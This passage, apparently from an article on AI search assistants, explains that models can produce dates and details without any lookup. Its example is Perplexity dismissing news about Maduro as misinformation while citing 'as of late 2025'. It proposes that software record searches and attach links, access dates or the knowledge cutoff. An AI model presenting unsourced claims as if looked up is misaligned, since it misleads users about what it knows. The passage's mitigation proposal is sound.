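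A model can also generate all of these details without having looked anything up. Perplexity's answer about Maduro included a date, "as of late 2025", and still misled the user by dismissing the news as misinformation. A developer can partly prevent this by having the software, which records each search, add the links and access dates. If no search took place, the software could show the model's knowledge cutoff instead.
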